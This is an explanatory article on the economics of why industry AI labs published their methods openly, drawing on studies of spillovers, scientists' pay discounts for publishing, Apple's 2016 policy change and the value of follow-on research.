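# Why industry AI labs published their methods openly

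## What it means for an AI lab to publish its methods

An AI lab publishes its methods when it describes how it built a system in enough detail for a skilled outsider to reproduce the technique. From about 2013, some of the largest AI companies let their research scientists publish what they found. Google, Facebook (now Meta) and OpenAI sent papers to the same conferences as universities, and anyone, including competitors, could read them. Why companies would share methods with their rivals, and whether they will continue, is mostly a question of economics, though safety has also become a factor in recent years.

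Nearly all the AI systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training uses examples to adjust these numbers until the program does its task well. To build a neural network, a company needs a design (the architecture), training data, a training procedure and a lot of computing power. It can disclose any of these and keep the rest secret.

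### What each kind of disclosure gives a rival

| Form | What it usually contains | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The design, the training procedure, and experiments that compare the method with older ones | Rebuild the technique with its own code, data and computers |
| Code | The programs that define or train the model | Rebuild the technique faster and with fewer mistakes, though it still pays for the training |
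| Open weights | The trained parameters, as a download | Run and adapt that model at once, without necessarily learning how to make the next one |
| Technical report | The company's own account of a model, as detailed as the company likes | Anything from a near-complete reconstruction to very little |
| Blog post | An announcement with results and examples | Learn that something is possible, seldom how |

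These labels are used loosely, "technical report" most of all. OpenAI's March 2023 report on its GPT-4 model gives extensive test results but omits the model's size, architecture and training data. Some other companies' technical reports explain the architecture and training in detail. Even a bare announcement helps competitors, because a competitor who knows that a result is achievable has already made progress towards it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American public funding for computing, makes this point about secrecy in general.

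A company can release a model's weights without disclosing the data or training methods behind it. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, observe that releasing code makes it cheaper to reproduce and extend a piece of work, and that releasing weights makes it cheaper still. The saving from weights applies to the model itself, not to the process of making it. When Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Toronto start-up, released its 101-language model Aya in February 2024, it included the training datasets so that outsiders could recreate the model as well as run it. The parent company still holds back proprietary data and some performance improvements, according to Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*. When the software firm ServiceNow publishes work close to its products, it replaces its own datasets with public ones, so readers get the technique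 but not the data that makes it profitable.

Companies are also less likely than universities to share code. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled papers from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found 94 that presented a new model. The teams behind 69 of them had released their code. The rate was about 81% among purely academic teams, and the researchers' statistical model estimates that it was some 32 percentage points lower, at just under half, among purely industrial teams. The sample is small and the estimate is rough. It is also a better measure of convenience than of secrecy, because a competent team can still rebuild the method from a good paper without the code.

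Readers of a paper still need money to use its methods. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The world's largest robotics laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon University, had an annual budget of $90 million. For very large models, then, the readers best able to act on a paper are other rich companies, which compete with the publisher. Know-how gives the publisher some protection. Ahmed and Wahed note that researchers only partly understand why these networks work and that much of the skill of training them has never been written down, so a rival may need to hire someone who has done it before.

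### How publishing became normal

At the start of the 2010s, the researchers advancing this kind of machine learning worked largely in universities, where a scientist's career depends on publications. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, surprised most of the field by winning the ImageNet contest, a yearly test of how well programs recognise objects in photographs. Hinton's group had trained the network on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. The approach, which became known as deep learning, improved with more computing power, and large technology companies had that power. In 2013 Hinton sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his lab and moved there with two graduate students. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* begins its account of academics leaving for industry with this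 sale.

Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. The firms let their new employees keep publishing, and a publication record also helped researchers get hired. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared scientists whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar scientists whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

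Facebook founded its AI lab, FAIR, in 2013, and Mark Zuckerberg made a surprise appearance at NeurIPS to announce it. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) treats that appearance as the moment AI research moved from universities to big technology companies. Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired to run the lab, kept a post at New York University. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders promised to encourage its researchers to publish.

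Ahmed and Wahed measured how company publishing at AI conferences changed after the 2012 deep learning breakthrough. They collected 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 computer science conferences, ten of them in AI. They used the other 47 to estimate how many papers companies would have published at the AI conferences without the breakthrough. By this estimate, 46 large technology firms published about 44 extra papers a year at each AI conference. Across all the conferences and years, these firms averaged 23 papers per conference per year. The gap widened to roughly 180 papers per conference in 2019. Large companies outside technology showed no change.

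These figures count any paper with at least one company author. When Ahmed and Wahed divided each paper among its authors' employers, the increase for the large technology firms fell by half, to 22. Most of the growth came from joint work with universities. Across companies of all kinds, these joint papers rose by about 41 a year per conference, while papers by company staff alone rose by 8. Professors and doctoral students have little use for a collaboration that cannot end in a paper, so the trend may partly reflect their need to publish. Ahmed and Wahed also concede that companies may have moved effort into AI from other branches of computer science, which would inflate the estimates for the later years. Paper counts also don't measure how much each paper disclosed.

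Corporate laboratories at AT&T, Du Pont, IBM and Xerox once produced inventions such as the transistor, the laser and the graphical user interface. But over the three decades before 2020, according to the studies that Ahmed and Wahed review, companies in general cut back on research and increasingly left basic science to universities. AI research clearly moved in the opposite direction, though Ahmed and Wahed do not explain why.

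### The spillover problem

Economists had reason to expect the general decline. The standard account, which dates from around 1960, rests on the fact that knowledge costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a firm that pays for research cannot easily sell the result, because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Any single buyer can also copy it and destroy the seller's monopoly. If the firm keeps the result to itself, the secret leaks anyway, since using it in a product reveals part of it and employees take the rest to their next job.

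Patents let a firm charge for only some of the benefits of its research. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that property, another inventor who goes on to examine chemically related metals, and anyone who builds on that inventor's work. No patent system could trace and charge them all. Economists use the term "spillover" for the benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it. The larger the spillover, the weaker the firm's reason to do the research.

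Basic research suffers most, because its only use is as an input to further research. Arrow concluded that it is likely to have commercial value for a firm only if the firm can stop others from using it. The economist Richard Nelson had reached a related view in a 1959 paper on basic science. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls arguing that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories, which have a much stronger habit of making their findings fully public. Both economists thought that society gains when knowledge circulates freely, but they worried that a private firm has little reason to pay for that circulation.

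On this account, a company should do little basic research and keep its findings to itself. The AI labs of the 2010s did a great deal of research, some of it basic, and published much of it openly. Why they did the research is easier to explain than why they published it. According to the National Research Council, firms fund some fundamental work to keep up with the frontier of science, spot ideas emerging from other people's research, and work out what their rivals are doing, none of which requires them to publish anything.

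Later evidence suggests that companies respond to spillovers much as the theory says. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, followed 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Firms produced more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when rivals' inventions did. This makes it hard to attribute the AI labs' openness to companies generally not caring who uses their science.

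Google's Transformer shows how large a spillover can be. In June 2017, eight researchers published the design of this new neural network for handling language. Earlier networks mostly read a sentence one word after another. The Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the words in a passage at once, which makes it much quicker to train on large amounts of text. OpenAI used the design to build the language models behind ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022 and which became a direct challenge to Google. Aidan Gomez, one of the eight researchers, went on to co-found Cohere, which also sells language models. Google's knowledge leaked in both of the ways Arrow described, through an idea that anyone could copy and an employee who left with the know-how.

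Publishing the Transformer was not clearly a mistake for Google. The company used it heavily in its own products, and its researchers had borrowed the central idea from an attention mechanism for translation that a group at the University of Montreal published in 2014. Keeping its findings secret might have delayed Google's rivals by a year or two, or by less, but nobody can say how many researchers would have gone elsewhere as a result.

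### The lab's choice as a comparison

The puzzle becomes more tractable if one treats each decision to publish as a sum. A lab publishes a finding when

*cheaper hiring + better research + a stronger market position > a shorter lead over rivals + harm from misuse.*

Nobody can quantify these terms exactly, and few managers would write them down this way. But each of the usual explanations for openness or secrecy amounts to a claim that one term is large.

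The hiring explanation depends on scientists wanting to publish. If they accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, or refuse to join a lab that denies it, openness saves the company money. Ahmed, in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes a conflict between scientists, who want to publish, and firms, which want to limit what gets out. He finds that recruitment drives lead firms to publish more AI research, mainly in the fields where demand for staff has risen.

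Others believe that publishing improves the research, because outsiders test a method, find its faults and extend it, and the lab can then use what they learn. The benefit is smaller when a model costs so much to train that few outsiders can work on it.

Publishing can strengthen a company's market position. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that it can impress investors and customers, and that making a technique public first can prevent a competitor from patenting it. A company may also profit when a technology becomes cheap and common, if the company sells something else that people use with it.

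The value of a lead depends on how much money there is to make. A head start of some months was worth little when few AI products earned much, but it is worth far more once customers pay for the best model. The same lab may therefore publish in one year and refuse in another, even if its scientists and its beliefs about openness have not changed. A lab may also publish some findings and not others. ServiceNow, for instance, is less inclined to publish on technologies it is currently building into products.

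The safety case for withholding methods rests on the harm that someone might do with a published technique. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, so it affects the decision to publish only to the extent that managers care about those people or expect the harm to lead to lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether safety motivated a decision, because a lab that withholds a paper to protect its lead looks the same as one that withholds it to prevent misuse, and either can give safety as its reason.

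The explanations lead to different predictions about what labs will do when circumstances change. If the main benefit of publishing is hiring, a lab that stops should lose researchers to labs that still allow it. If the main purpose is to compete with stronger companies, a company should stop publishing once it takes the lead. If a lab's main concern is misuse, it should withhold dangerous findings but keep publishing harmless ones, even those that would help a rival. Since 2023, several labs have tightened their rules on what their researchers may publish.

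## Publishing as a way to hire and keep researchers

Speaking in London in 2016, Yann LeCun said Facebook persuaded talented researchers to join FAIR by allowing, and in fact requiring, them to publish their work. He argued that scientists build their careers on intellectual impact, so a company that forbids them to describe their work will "basically ruin their career". In *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds might...*, Shead contrasted this policy with Apple's, which at the time barred researchers from discussing their work in public.

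LeCun was recruiting for his own lab, so his remark was partly an advertisement. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the competing lab OpenAI, made much the same point in private, writing in a 2016 email that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment, at least in the short term. Ahmed found that recruiting leads firms to publish more AI research, which suggests that companies acted on this belief.

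### Papers as credentials

Employers find it hard to judge a researcher whose past work is secret. A published paper helps because expert reviewers have assessed it, other researchers may have cited it or built on it, and anyone thinking of hiring the author can read it. Authors also keep the credit when they change jobs. Someone who spends five years at a company that bans publication cannot show the next employer those results, and might reasonably want more money in return.

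The job market for computer scientists rewards papers. Miserocchi and colleagues followed the careers of about 150,000 researchers and found that each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of working for one of six big technology firms, an increase equal to about 7% of the average chance. When they compared accepted and rejected conference authors, the effect was largest among students and postdocs, who have little else to show an employer. For this group, an accepted paper also raised the chance of joining one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points.

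Publications also help a lab recruit people who didn't write them. According to 9to5Mac, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, said in 2015 that strong researchers ask who their colleagues would be, whether they would remain part of the scientific community and how much freedom they would have. Applicants can see from a lab's papers who works there. A secretive lab may employ equally good people, but applicants can't tell. When a lab that publishes hires a well-known author, the next hire also becomes easier.

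*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) broadly supports Bengio's list. It surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities. Between 64% and 70% rated each of these as extremely important in a job: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, interesting technical challenges, and the ability to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same of salary. But only 11% of the people contacted completed the survey, and it did not list publishing as a factor. Researchers may care about publishing as part of their professional culture, or they may care about good colleagues and hard problems, which a secretive company can also offer.

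### What biologists gave up in order to publish

If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay for a job that allows it. Stern (1999) tested this on biologists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a working paper later published in *Management Science* in 2004.

Stern began with two reasons why a firm might let its scientists publish. Scientists may have a taste for science, in which case the firm can pay them less. Or taking part in the scientific community may make the firm's research more productive, because its staff hear about discoveries earlier and understand them better. In that case the firm earns more, and its scientists may bargain for a share of the gain, which pushes their pay up. Stern's model combines the two in an equation for the wage *w*:

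*w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S*

Here *γ* is the scientist's ability, and *β₀* is what a unit of ability is worth to any firm. *S* is 1 if the firm lets its staff take part in open science and 0 if it does not. *β* is the extra productivity that openness brings, *φ* is the share of that gain the scientist captures, and *α* is the value the scientist places on openness. Open firms pay less when *α* is larger than *φβ*. Any wage discount in the data is therefore net of the scientist's share of the productivity gain, and scientists may value openness by more than the discount.

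The discount is difficult to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Comparing a star at an open firm with an average scientist at a secretive one might suggest that scientists give up no pay for openness. Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person. Biologists finishing a postdoctoral fellowship, a temporary research job after the doctorate, often receive several offers before accepting one. The scientist's ability is the same for every offer, so it cannot explain why one pays more than another.

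Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs and were open to working outside universities. He recruited them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website where biologists posted their résumés. The replies covered 107 people and 223 offers. Stern dropped jobs that did not involve research and people with only one offer, which left 66 biologists with 166 offers. For each offer, Stern asked about the salary, whether the scientist could publish, how strongly the employer rewarded publishing, and whether the scientist could continue an existing project.

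The estimated difference in pay depends heavily on the comparison. Stern used logarithms of salary, which the table converts to percentages.

| Comparison | Salary when the employer allows publication |
|---|---|
| Offers to different people | About 3% higher, indistinguishable from zero |
| Offers to the same person | 24% lower |
| Same person, adjusting for promotion prospects, bonuses and stock options | 21% lower |
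| Same person, adjusting for the type of employer | 16% lower |
| Same person, with all these adjustments, excluding academic jobs | 13% lower |

Stern summarises the result as a 25% discount, and most accounts of the hiring explanation use a figure of about that size. But part of that discount reflects the difference in pay between universities and companies. The last row of the table is more relevant to an AI company deciding whether to let its staff publish, and the discount there is about half as large and only marginally significant. The estimates in the table also depend on only about ten offers that did not allow publication, because about 91% of the offers with an answer to the question did.

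Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the pay discount may partly reflect career concerns. A young biologist might accept less money now because publications will help them get a better job later. Stern tried to account for this by asking about promotion and career prospects, but these questions are unlikely to capture every career concern. The employer saves money either way, though perhaps not for long if the scientist is publishing in order to leave.

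AI researchers also work in a very different market from Stern's sample, where the average salary was about $62,000. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. In that study, the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that had grown fivefold since 2001. It is unclear whether people on such salaries would give up a quarter of their pay, a fixed sum, or nothing to publish.

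Even so, a discount as large as Stern's would be worth having. Suppose a lab employs 200 researchers who would each cost $400,000 a year if it banned publication. If they accept $300,000 because they can publish, the lab saves $20 million a year. With a 13% discount, it saves about $10 million. Saving $20 million might matter to a company with a small AI business, but it would make little difference to one that earns billions from its models.

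### Scientists who would give up publishing for free

Doctoral candidates differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 candidates in science and engineering who were about to enter the job market. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but more than a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up without extra pay.

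In a survey for *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The difference between the salaries is each scientist's price for giving up publication. The jobs were hypothetical, whereas Stern's biologists held real offers, but the method shows the whole range of prices instead of the average. A few scientists seemed to regard writing papers as a burden.

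The price was higher among people who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. This matters for companies because the second group is more likely to apply. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. AI may be a partial exception, because researchers who want to train very large models need a company's computers however they feel about publishing.

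Scientists who considered themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, put a higher price on publishing, but they also expected higher pay wherever they worked. Sauermann and Roach (2011) wrote in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, an earlier version of their argument, that able scientists cost a firm no less than others when it lets them publish, and more when it doesn't. A firm that allows publishing therefore saves the extra amount it would have had to pay the same people not to publish.

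A secretive company can therefore save money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. In the illustrative lab, if a third of the 200 researchers would have given up publishing without extra pay, openness saves about $13 million instead of $20 million. A secretive rival that could fill all its posts with such people would pay no premium for secrecy. But Sauermann and Roach argue that it would probably end up with less able staff, and that firms are unlikely to hire top scientists without offering them the chance to publish.

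The most persuasive form of the hiring explanation is that openness may do less to lower the wage bill than to attract people who would otherwise go elsewhere. If progress in AI depends heavily on a small number of exceptional researchers, losing five of the 200 could cost a lab far more than $20 million, especially if one of them would have made an advance as important as the Transformer.

Many researchers who joined large companies seem to have been willing to publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who moved to the six big technology firms with people who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years after the move, the first group's output of papers had fallen by about 57% relative to the second group's, and its output of AI papers by about 46%. Some of those who joined the firms may have published unusually quickly beforehand to get hired, which would exaggerate the decline.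 But the group also produced more highly cited AI papers after moving. Perhaps these researchers cared about publishing their best work, in which case a company could keep a good deal of their research unpublished without driving them away.

### Publication as a bargain

*Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2017) treats publication as a negotiation between a firm and its scientists. The two sides can agree on secrecy, a patent, a paper, or both a patent and a paper.

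Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year in salary to be able to publish, and the resulting papers would cost the company $40,000 a year in lost advantage. Both sides gain if the company allows publication and cuts the salary by any amount between $40,000 and $100,000. If the papers would cost the company $1 million a year and the researcher's preferences were the same, the company would do better to pay the full salary and prohibit publication.

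Patents make it easier for a company to let its researchers publish. A drug company can patent a molecule and then let its biologists write about it, so publication gives away relatively little to competitors. Patents protect a training method less well, because a rival can use it inside its own data centre without anyone noticing. AI companies have some protection because large models are expensive and require unwritten know-how, but weaker patent protection probably still made publishing riskier for them than for the companies that employed Stern's biologists.

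Williams also describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, who took Stern's discount as their starting point. In it, an idea passes through several stages before it becomes a product. Scientists who choose their own approach accept lower wages, but they sometimes pursue interesting questions that bring the product no closer. A firm can direct them to the most profitable work if it pays them more. It should leave them free at the early stages, when any payoff is distant and uncertain, and start directing them near the end. It should switch earlier when the final product is worth more. The model deals with control over research rather than publication, but freedom to publish is a similar perk, and a firm would have similar reasons to withdraw it as a product approached the market.

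### Apple's decision to publish

Apple is the closest thing to a natural test because it began with an almost complete ban on publishing. In 2015 the company had not published any AI papers, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, and its AI teams were told to lock their offices whenever they left. Apple's researchers could attend conferences but presented nothing, and they named their employer only when someone asked. Apple did not allow new recruits to announce their jobs on LinkedIn or Twitter. Bengio said that really strong people would not go into such an environment, but Apple was still hiring dozens of people.

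In October 2016 Apple recruited Russ Salakhutdinov, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its director of AI research. That December, at the NeurIPS conference, he announced that the company would start publishing its research. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research in bid to attract talent* (2016) reported that the aim was to attract and keep talented researchers. Fortune (2016) reported that Apple's earlier ban on publishing had hurt its ability to recruit. Apple's first AI paper appeared before the end of December.

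Apple hired Salakhutdinov, one of the field's leading academics, while its publishing ban was still in force, which suggests that secrecy did not always prevent such hires. But he kept his university post, and he announced the new policy within about two months of being hired. He may have known that the change was coming, or made it a condition of joining.

Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) predicted that publishing would make it easier for Apple to build its AI team, particularly when recruiting professors. Some later evidence fits this prediction. HotHardware's *Apple Poached Dozens Of Google's AI Experts To Bolster A Secret Research Lab* describes an analysis of LinkedIn profiles that found a wave of moves from Google to Apple beginning in 2018. The recruits included John Giannandrea, who became Apple's top AI executive, and Samy Bengio, a senior director of its AI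 research. Apple also followed through on its announcement, and its *Machine Learning Research* website lists papers for every year from 2017 to 2025.

But it is hard to credit the publication policy with these hires. Apple was trying to catch up in AI and had plenty of money to spend on staff. It was also relaxing other kinds of secrecy, and it later hosted a machine learning symposium and joined an industry group on AI practices. A former engineer quoted in BuzzFeed's *Apple is the NSA of AI* recalled that colleagues who sat side by side could not share what they knew, which would also put off many people who had no interest in writing papers. HotHardware describes the Zurich lab that took in some of the Google researchers as secretive, so its recruits evidently accepted a fair amount of secrecy. Testing the policy's effect would require comparing the share of candidates who accepted Apple's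 offers before and after December 2016, and only Apple has those figures. The episode is good evidence that Apple's managers thought secrecy was driving recruits away, but it does little to show that they were right.

### Advertising staff to rivals

The published papers that help a lab recruit a researcher also help other labs poach them. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers with AI papers were still more likely to move to the big technology firms after they had started work, and that these firms drew people from smaller companies as well as universities. The effect lasted for at least three years after a researcher's first AI paper. A small company that lets its staff publish may therefore spend money finding good researchers and establishing their reputations, then lose them to a firm like Google.

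The wage discount may then be only temporary. Sauermann and Roach warn that scientists who accept lower pay because papers improve their prospects may later demand a raise or leave. Those who publish because they believe in open science are less risky to hire, since they have less reason to use their reputation to get better pay or another job. Employers cannot easily tell the two groups apart when they hire.

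A ban on publishing would not necessarily solve the problem, because ambitious researchers can foresee that it would make changing jobs harder. Some would refuse the job, and others would ask for more money from the start. The company has to choose between attracting good people who may leave and keeping people whom rivals know less about. A lab that needs to build a team quickly is often better off with the first option.

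The largest companies are less likely to lose researchers by publishing, because they can match most outside offers. They can also use other organisations' papers to decide whom to recruit. This may help to explain why Google and Facebook were comfortable with open publication in the 2010s, and it suggests that smaller companies needed a stronger reason to publish.

A company can also publish a method without naming the researchers behind it. When Apple launched its *Machine Learning Journal* in July 2017, the first article was a rewritten version of an earlier research paper, and Fortune (2017) noted that the researchers' names had been removed. Whatever Apple's motive, leaving out names makes it harder for competitors to identify researchers to poach, but it also keeps the researchers from using the article to show their work to future employers. Apple's researchers were already named on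 the original paper, but a lab that published only anonymous work would give away its methods and lose most of the recruiting benefit.

Hiring is a weaker explanation for FAIR's decision to make publishing compulsory. Allowing researchers to publish would have satisfied those who wanted to without forcing those who didn't. A requirement might still help recruitment by keeping the lab visible and assuring applicants that managers would not quietly discourage papers. But Sauermann and Roach note that some firms may want publication more than their scientists do, and that many firms reward staff for publishing. Such firms may expect publishing to improve the research.

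## Publishing as a way to improve the lab's own research

A lab might gain from publishing even if none of its scientists asked to. In *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish* (2023), the computer graphics researcher Aaron Hertzmann calls it a big mistake to treat publication as a perk like holidays or free snacks, because writing papers is part of doing research well. He expects research to be much worse on average if researchers write only internal reports, an alternative that many managers would prefer. If he is right, a lab that stops publishing will do worse research even if it keeps all its staff.

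Hertzmann makes an exception for projects with a single fixed goal, such as putting a person on the moon, which can succeed without publishing papers. A lab that puts most of its effort into one very large model looks much like such a project.

### Writing for critical readers

Authors often discover gaps in their reasoning when they try to explain it to a stranger. Hertzmann recalls wanting to ignore an awkward question, or a closely related paper that his team found late, but having to address it because reviewers would ask. Internal reports rarely get such scrutiny, so they are easy to write lazily.

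In 2004, SIGGRAPH, a leading computer graphics conference, rejected one of his papers, partly because it handled the forces on a body's centre of mass crudely. His team had thought this detail inessential, but they fixed it, and the conference accepted a far better paper the next year. Conference reviewers give criticism this detailed for free. A company would otherwise have to pay a lot for it, and most professors would not answer the request.

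LeCun, who had recently left Meta, made a harsher version of the argument in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika. He holds that unpublished work is not research, "because you can fool yourself". He has seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industry labs and come to look amazing because nobody challenged or checked them. He argues that scientists who must publish use better methods because they expect hostile reviewers. This may explain why FAIR made publishing compulsory, since the people most likely to fool themselves may not volunteer for outside review.

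Publication also helps managers decide which projects to support. Research may take twenty years to affect a product, and few managers can judge its prospects in the meantime. LeCun suggests they watch how outsiders respond. If a paper wins a conference award or receives two hundred citations in a few months, the company should probably look at it again.

Both men have built their careers on publishing, and their evidence is mostly personal experience. Hertzmann concedes that reviewers tend to favour small, safe advances, and that a lab can publish many papers without producing anything useful. Still, the basic claim is plausible, because people are poor judges of their own work and their colleagues may have reasons to hold back criticism.

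### Reaching colleagues and blocking patents

People at large companies often don't know what their own researchers know. According to a story Hertzmann heard second-hand, a Microsoft vice president around 2006 wanted a games system that players could control by moving their bodies. The team working on the system, which became the Kinect, had a depth sensor but could not reliably work out a player's pose from its readings. They searched online for papers on the problem and noticed that some of the best came from Microsoft's own lab, Microsoft Research.

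Hertzmann tells a similar story about IBM. In 1970 one of its researchers published the design of the relational database, which organises information in tables. Hertzmann says nobody at IBM paid attention until Larry Ellison read the paper and founded Oracle to sell such databases. IBM then built its own version, Db2, which became very profitable.

The IBM story is an odd argument for openness, because the paper helped create a major competitor before it earned IBM anything. It supports publishing only if IBM would otherwise have left the idea unused. The Kinect story is more persuasive, though a better internal directory might also have solved the problem. Hertzmann doubts that a directory would have worked, because researchers hate filling in databases and a list of reports does not show who the real experts are. Either way, the benefit should be smaller at a lab whose researchers already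 work on the company's main product.

A paper can also protect a company's freedom to use its own invention. Patent offices are supposed to grant patents only for inventions that are new compared with what is already public (the prior art). If a lab keeps a new training technique secret, a rival might later invent the same technique, patent it and sue the lab. A dated paper would have counted as prior art and blocked the patent, but a confidential report would not.

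*A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over* (Jee and Sohn, 2023) cites earlier research that treats this defensive publication as a deliberate strategy. But a company could get the same protection from a short technical description, without experiments or code, so the strategy cannot explain most of what the AI labs published.

### Learning from other people's research

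Even the largest lab produces only a small part of the research it uses. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm does not automatically benefit from the rest. It needs absorptive capacity, which they defined as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends mainly on what the firm's people already know. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively.

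A firm builds absorptive capacity partly by doing research of its own. If it stays out of a field early on, it may later be unable to understand what others have discovered there. This weakens the standard argument that firms should leave basic research to others because rivals can copy the results, since a firm that does no basic research would be bad at copying it.

A secretive lab with good scientists can still read everyone else's papers, so the case for publishing depends on what papers leave out. Researchers tend to share failed experiments and practical tricks with people they know. In a 1990 paper on why firms pay for basic research, the economist Nathan Rosenberg compared that research to a ticket of admission to an information network. Lim (2000), in a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, likewise treats connections with outside scientists as one way firms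 develop absorptive capacity. Scientists who never present anything have less to offer in these exchanges, and Hertzmann warns that academics may see the companies that employ them as taking without giving back.

Isolation can also limit a group's ability to learn. Cohen and Levinthal write that colleagues who share a specialised language communicate well with each other but may stop absorbing outside ideas, a problem known as "not invented here" syndrome. They cite a study in which project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together.

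A lab may be able to keep its own methods secret and still learn from what others publish. This stops working if the other leading labs also keep their methods secret, because there is then much less to learn from. Each lab would gain from the others' openness, but no lab can ensure that the others publish by publishing its own methods.

### What outsiders' work was worth to companies

The best evidence that companies profit from publishing comes from *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025), which examines what happens when outsiders build on a company's papers. Shvadron measures this "follow-on research" by counting the outside papers that cite a company's paper, the papers that cite those, and the papers that cite those in turn.

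IBM's work on superconductors shows how the benefit might arise. In 1986, IBM researchers Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first material that conducts electricity without resistance at comparatively high temperatures. Scientists around the world reproduced the process and improved it. Sixteen IBM patents cite the original paper, and Shvadron puts their value to IBM at $146 million. Another 563 IBM patents cite follow-on research and are worth an estimated $1.9 billion, about 13 times as much.

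IBM cannot credit all of that $1.9 billion to its decision to publish. Outsiders wrote 6,166 papers that cite Bednorz and Müller's discovery, about 64,000 papers cite those, and another 381,000 cite that second group. With some 450,000 papers in the chain, an IBM patent could easily cite one of them even if the invention had little to do with the original discovery. IBM might also have made some of the later inventions without any outside help.

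The same caution applies to companies in general. Only 7% of the papers that American public companies published between 1980 and 2000 were cited directly by the same company's patents. For another 33%, the company's patents cited follow-on research instead, and the remaining 60% had no link to the company's patents. Shvadron takes the indirect links as a sign that research and invention are more closely connected than direct citations suggest. But only about 7 of those 33 percentage points come from patents that cited a paper which itself cited the company's work. The other 26 points depend on longer chains of citations, where the connection may be slight.

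#### Using chance to measure the effect

Citation counts alone cannot show that follow-on research helps a company. An important discovery attracts outside researchers and also encourages the company to invest more, so citations and investment would rise together even if the outsiders contributed nothing. Shvadron therefore looked for papers that received extra attention for a reason unrelated to their quality, and found such a reason in how publishers assembled printed journals.

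Publishers usually placed articles in issues roughly in the order editors accepted them. Scientists browsing in a library were more likely to pick up an issue with an article by a famous author, and might then notice the other articles in it. A company's paper could therefore gain readers through luck. Shvadron measured fame by the h-index. A scientist with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. Shvadron added the two highest h-indexes among the other authors in the issue, and compared papers from the same journal and year. Doubling that sum increased follow-on research by about 7%.

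Two checks support the method. The fame of authors in a randomly chosen issue did not predict follow-on research, and the effect was stronger before scientists began reading journals online in the early 2000s.

The main sample contains about 156,000 papers that 1,522 American public companies published between 1990 and 2012. In simplified form, Shvadron estimates:

*P = β ln(F) + controls*

Here *P* is the probability of an outcome, such as a later patent, and *F* is the amount of follow-on research. The controls account for the company, the journal and year, and the prominence of the paper's authors. Doubling *F* adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to ln(*F*), so the probability rises by about 0.69*β*. The table gives this increase for several outcomes.

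| Outcome for the company | Average probability | Probability if follow-on research doubles |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's company authors publish again | 51% | 59% |
| They file a patent five or more years later | 30% | 37% |
| At least one still publishes there ten or more years later | 25% | 33% |
| They publish again with university co-authors | 44% | 53% |
| The company hires a renowned scientist in a related area | 8% | 12% |

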